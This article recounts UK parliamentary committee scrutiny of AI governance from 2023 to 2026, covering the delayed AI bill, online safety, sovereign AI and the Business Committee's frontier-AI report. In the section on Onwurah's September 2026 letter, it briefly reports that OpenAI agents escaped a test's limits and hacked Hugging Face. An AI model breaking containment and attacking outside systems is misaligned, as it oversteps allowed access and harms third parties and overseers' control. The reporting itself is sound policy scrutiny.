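The committee published the government's formal response to the interim report on 16 November, according to the committee's record. By then Clark had written to Donelan about AI governance, and she replied on 24 November, according to the list of inquiry publications in the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

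When Donelan appeared before the committee in December, she said that every country would eventually have to legislate but that the UK should understand the risks first. She said a law would take about a year to pass, while companies were likely to release their next models within six months, and that hasty rules could stifle innovation. She opposed a single AI regulator because it would be slow to set up and would duplicate the work of other regulators. Her most senior official, Sarah Munby, added that many existing laws require particular outcomes, such as fair treatment, so regulators often needed to issue guidance rather than seek new powers.

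Clark asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to consider the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that alone, which didn't really answer the question. Uncertainty about future models is a reason to delay detailed rules, but it is a weak reason to delay a duty to consider principles the government had already published.

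But some members of the committee agreed with her. Metcalfe was pleased that there was no bill, because the people demanding one could not tell him what it should do. In November he had doubted that members still fully agreed on the need for legislation. Katherine Fletcher, another Conservative, had worried that MPs might "regulate something that we do not understand" and leave only large developers able to afford the safety checks. Clark and Crouch were Conservatives too, so members of the governing party disagreed with one another.

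### The final report

The committee agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, the day after the prime minister called a general election, and published it on 28 May. It addressed the recommendations to whichever party won. The committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, describes the report as the last of that Parliament.

The committee had softened its position on legislation. It had earlier asked for a bill in the next session, but now said the new government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

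The committee called the £10 million that the government had announced to help regulators respond to AI "clearly insufficient", particularly compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers. The communications regulator Ofcom, for instance, was taking on new online safety duties while preparing for AI. The committee had also asked for a review of regulators' powers. In December Donelan described this as continuous work, which her department was not doing as formally as the committee wanted, but by May the government had confirmed that it would carry out the review.

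The committee also raised concerns about the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test frontier models. Nine companies had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test new models for the most serious risks before release. Clifford had told MPs that the agreement was not binding and that companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". The committee had since seen reports that the institute was struggling to get access to unreleased models, and said this would be "a major concern" if accurate. It warned that releasing models without the promised tests would undermine the institute's work and public trust. This was a stronger argument for a law than the one about regulators' duties, because no existing regulator could make up for a company's refusal to allow testing.

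The committee kept all twelve challenges but changed its mind about some of them. In 2023 it had said that AI governance had to be an international undertaking, but in 2024 it thought a global regime might be neither realistic nor desirable. It also became a little more definite about existential risk, writing that the risk might not be "an immediate concern" but that policymakers should not ignore it, even though they should concentrate mainly on the present.

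### The new government's response

Labour won the election in July 2024. The new government's response to the report came out on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report itself, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). The government agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on it shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also said it would help regulators develop guidance for their sectors.

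The government described this as agreement with the committee, but it was planning a different law. The law firm Wiggin quotes the government's plan for "highly targeted" legislation that would bind the "handful of companies" building the most powerful systems. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reports that the government also intended to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. These plans had more to do with the institute's access problem than with the duty on regulators that Clark's committee had sought in 2023.

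The bill was then delayed. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that for the great majority of AI systems, regulation should come at the point of use, close to the approach the committee had supported in 2023. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Narayan in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

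## AI scrutiny under Chi Onwurah since 2024

Greg Clark's committee held one broad inquiry into AI. Since Chi Onwurah became chair in September 2024, the committee has examined AI across separate inquiries into harmful algorithms, AI and copyright, digital government, science diplomacy and low-energy computing. AI is only part of the subject in some of these. In its 2026 report on digital government, for example, the committee warned that relying on a few large technology providers creates an "unacceptable point of weakness" for public infrastructure, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026).

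Narrow inquiries let members return to the same problem and ask ministers what they have done about it. But none of these was mainly about frontier AI, so Onwurah and her colleagues have discussed its risks mostly in letters, hearings and debates rather than in agreed reports.

### Misinformation and harmful algorithms

In summer 2024, riots broke out after false claims spread online about the identity of an attacker who had killed three girls in Southport. That November, the committee opened an inquiry into social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms. It questioned Meta, TikTok, X and Google in public, and heard from Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023.

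The committee published its report in July 2025. Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so their algorithms favour posts that hold people's attention, including false and inflammatory ones. The act deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, and the committee concluded that it did too little about misinformation that is legal but harmful. It proposed five principles for online safety law:

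- **Public safety:** companies, the government and the police should work together against misinformation that algorithms amplify.
- **Free and safe expression:** measures against misinformation should respect the right to free speech.
- **Responsibility:** users should answer for what they post, and platforms for the harmful content they amplify.
- **Control:** users should have a say over their personal data and what they see.
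- **Transparency:** public authorities should be able to examine and understand the technology.

The committee also wanted a law to give generative AI services, which produce text, images or video on request, duties like those of other high-risk online services. In its reply that October, the government said the act already covered AI-generated content and declined to legislate. The committee opened a follow-up inquiry in March 2026.

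By that summer ministers were less satisfied with the act. At a hearing on 8 July 2026, Liz Kendall, then science secretary, said that AI chatbots "were not really around" when debate on the act began (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). She said it was "just not good enough" that the act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force.

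Allison Gardner, a Labour member, pointed out a remaining gap. After recent unrest in Belfast, the committee had asked Kendall how she would make social media companies deal with viral material that could incite disorder. Kendall had replied that Ofcom's new crisis measures would apply to messaging services and generative AI only if they met the act's definition of a "user-to-user" service. This broadly means a service where people encounter what other users post, so a chatbot that makes a fake video for one person may fall outside it. A year earlier, the committee had asked the government to close this kind of gap.

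Tom Collins, also Labour, argued that how algorithms select content was a bigger problem than the content available. Researchers had told him that feeds often show people extreme material opposed to their own views, because distressed and polarised users are easier to keep engaged. Kendall agreed, and said she was interested in making it easier to reset algorithms. She also planned to look at labels for AI-generated content over the summer and autumn. A joint taskforce on online advertising had about 11 strands of work, according to Onwurah, but had not yet published any recommendations.

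The government's largest step was a planned ban on social media for under-16s. Kendall said the platforms had been given a chance to make their services safe and had failed. The ban would leave the algorithms unchanged for adults, so it would meet little of what the committee asked for in 2025.

Members also followed up on copyright at the same hearing. In March 2026 the government had stepped back from earlier plans on the use of creative work to train AI. Gardner said that creators cannot give permission or get paid if they do not know who is using their work. She suggested looking at a backbench bill that would make data-gathering bots identify themselves and their purpose. Kendall had not seen the bill but said that transparency and payment for smaller creators were still under review.

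### The case for sovereign AI

The committee's most prominent AI argument of 2026 was about access to the technology. Onwurah had already raised the power of foreign technology companies in a Commons debate in March, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, had said that big tech needed to be treated as a state. Onwurah asked who that state's citizens would be, since the British public had not elected these companies.

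In *Science diplomacy*, published on 7 July 2026, the committee called for a strategy on sovereign capability, meaning control over technologies the country cannot risk losing. The inquiry began in April 2025 as a study of how research could support diplomacy, growth and national security. The committee held five public sessions and received over 50 written submissions. Members chose health, quantum technology and space as their examples, and most witnesses came from those fields.

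AI became central because of events in the United States. In June 2026 the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using the latest models from Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, by imposing export controls on them. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that OpenAI's latest models then went only to a small group of US organisations approved by the Trump administration. The committee had questioned ministers on science diplomacy in March, before these restrictions.

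The UK government had treated sovereignty partly as leverage, reasoning that the UK does not need to own every layer of a technology, from chips to finished models, if it has something its allies need. The committee thought the American decision showed the weakness of this approach. It warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies", as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). When Onwurah presented the report to the Commons on 9 July, she called the restrictions a "watershed moment" and said they proved that a kill switch exists, according to the transcript on Beyond the Vote.

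The committee asked the government to define technological sovereignty, especially for AI, identify the most important supply chain dependencies, and use that analysis to decide what to invest in and buy. The government already sorted critical technologies into those the UK should own, those it should develop with others and those it only needed access to. Onwurah said the government applied this framework at too high a level to guide decisions. The committee also wanted more specialist investment funds, so that promising companies would not have to look abroad for money. Onwurah described DeepMind's sale to Google as perhaps the greatest regret.

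The government had resisted listing its sovereign capabilities on national security grounds. Out-Law's *Tech sovereignty* quotes the committee's reply that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark". This is a good argument for publishing priorities, though a detailed list of weaknesses might still help an attacker.

The restrictions are weaker evidence for building a British frontier model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says that Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them less than three weeks later, on 1 July. The UK's sovereign AI fund has £500 million, probably far too little to compete with the leading American companies. It would cost much less to find out which public services would fail if a foreign model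 became unavailable, and meeting the committee's request to identify dependencies would be a start.

At the hearing on 8 July, Kendall said she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. Onwurah told the Commons the next day that more clarity of this kind was needed. Kendall's department no longer existed when the government's reply fell due in early September.

### The delayed AI bill

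A British-owned model would make it harder for another country to cut off the UK's access, but it could be as dangerous as any other model. In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on a law to address the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. The bill did not appear, and during 2025 Onwurah called on ministers to introduce it.

Onwurah returned to the subject on 10 December 2025, in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, spoke at length about extinction and loss of human control. Onwurah intervened three times, twice on regulation and once on how select committees scrutinise AI. She said existing law already applied to AI and the question was whether it needed new rules as well. She compared AI with the internet. When she worked for Ofcom, governments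 had left the internet unregulated to support innovation. In her view, large companies had since taken over most of it, leaving it less varied and less safe than people might want.

The comparison supports acting early, but governments can still try to correct the harms she described, which were market power and poor online safety. Mohamed argued that people might not get a second chance with AI. Onwurah did not say whether she agreed.

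Onwurah also told MPs that Kendall had appeared before the committee the previous week and promised legislation where it was needed, but "did not commit to an AI Bill". She said the committee would hold Kendall to that promise. The promise was hard to enforce because it left the government to decide when legislation was needed.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, was more doubtful about a law on AI itself, which he said would be like regulating the wheel instead of the car. He argued that most of the harms MPs had described were already possible by other means, and that AI made them quicker and easier. He wanted rules on how people use AI and on the results, and warned against regulating a valuable technology "into insignificance". Nick Jennings had made a similar case to the committee in 2016.

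Wrigley then raised a problem for his own position. An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so the usual method of testing software against expected results is unreliable. A business using a model cannot fix this and often cannot see why it happens, so some duties may have to fall on the developer. Wrigley also limited his argument to current systems, calling a future general AI "a whole new question". The kind of AI bill the government had promised would have been aimed at developers working towards such systems.

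Other members have asked for new law on more immediate harms. At the July 2026 hearing, the Labour member Emily Darlington pressed Kendall to accept amendments against AI-generated fakes in politics. A fake announcement had claimed that George Freeman, a Conservative and former science minister, had joined Reform UK. Instead of what he called "whack-a-mole", he wanted a few clear principles, including a crime of stealing someone's identity and prison for technology platform directors who break the law. These proposals would help people impersonated with AI, but would not require developers to prove that new models are safe.

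Darlington also asked whether a standing committee could keep online law up to date. Kendall was open to the idea and observed that MPs vote on a finance bill every year, while the Online Safety Act had taken eight years. She did not want ministers to gain powers to change the law without proper scrutiny. An AI law would also be hard to keep up to date, since developers release new models every few months.

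### The letter of September 2026

Onwurah raised frontier risk more directly in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September 2026. In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter, which the committee published, she asked what the incident meant for the UK's approach to AI safety, whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate, and how confident the government was in companies' safety tests. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or ministers were considering "additional statutory requirements".

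She did not answer that question in the letter or call for a particular law, but she went further than in December, when she had asked in general terms whether AI needed new rules. She was now asking about a specific failure of containment and whether a promise from the company was enough.

The rest of the letter concerned Matt Clifford, who helped organise the Bletchley summit. Anthropic had given him a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of the research agency ARIA, much of whose work relates to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how officials had assessed it and how they would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

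Clifford decided to resign from ARIA two days later. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safeguards had "lasted five days". The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September, the deadline she had set. He wrote that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and in August agreed safeguards under which Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage. He added that the department's most senior official had approved the arrangement (McDonald, 2026).

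McDonald allowed Clifford to stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. In his resignation letter, Clifford said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The timing suggests that public criticism mattered, but Onwurah was not the only critic, and the government had been content with the arrangement until Clifford left.

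McDonald left the safety questions to Narayan, who was to reply separately. Five days later, in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee that shadows the business department, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a law possible but did not promise one.

### The loss of the AI remit

By then, Byrne had a stronger formal claim to scrutinise AI, because Andy Burnham's new government had abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work. Science and innovation went to an expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, Narayan worked from the Cabinet Office, and the culture department had "digital" in its name again. Peers used an urgent question that month to press the government on its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s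 AI plans*).

In September, new standing orders, the permanent rules of the Commons, created the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, or Business Committee, to examine the expanded department. Onwurah's committee went back to its old name and its narrow remit of examining the Government Office for Science. The government had also abolished the cabinet committee on digital and technology, and Research Agenda reported that no remaining cabinet committee had a specific brief for science or technology.

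On 15 September Onwurah's committee held a hearing on the changes. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists six witnesses, including Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, and Laura Gilbert, who leads AI work at the Tony Blair Institute. The other three came from the Campaign for Science and Engineering, the Startup Coalition and the think tank Re:State. No minister appeared, although three cabinet ministers had written to the committee about the changes the week before.

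The committee can still examine AI under its new remit, which is the same one it had during its first AI inquiry. It can still invite Narayan, but it has lost standing with ministers because it no longer has a department whose ministers expect to answer to it regularly. In October, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee described work that included studies of neuroscience and digital childhoods, and of low-energy computing. Both relate to AI, but neither concerns the safety of frontier models.

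### The Business Committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance in October. Its first hearing, on 13 October, began with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, appeared last, alongside senior officials.

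The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. In answer to the question Onwurah had asked in September, the report said that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company assessments differ. The UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, nearly two years after the government agreed that it needed one.

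The committee identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each:

- **Before release:** the UK has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It also lacks a legal power to obtain models for testing, independent checks on companies' safety claims, a requirement for safety evidence, and sufficient controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models.
- **During and after release:** companies have no general duty to report incidents, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Safeguards are too weak for models that developers release openly.
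- **For people affected:** the law offers too little compensation for harm and too little protection for whistleblowers.

It proposed five approaches that would work together: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. The committee agreed these proposals less than a month after its first hearing, though it had taken some evidence on AI earlier in the year. Such a law would be difficult to enforce against most of the leading developers because, as the committee acknowledged, they are outside the UK's jurisdiction. This helps explain why the committee also wants a convention.

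The government's formal reply is due in January 2027. Burnham responded to some of the same concerns at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, when Byrne asked about companies using AI to improve AI without human involvement. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister called for "a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) told him that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. Byrne wrote that Burnham had picked up many of the principles in his committee's report.

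Burnham's main proposal was an international agreement on four "guardrails". Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, summarised it on 3 December in a written answer to the Conservative MP David Reed, published as Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026). Elmore said the prime minister would also put AI safety at the top of the agenda when the UK led the G20 group of large economies. Elmore added that the institute continued to test the most capable models before release, but did not mention a law that would require companies to allow this testing.
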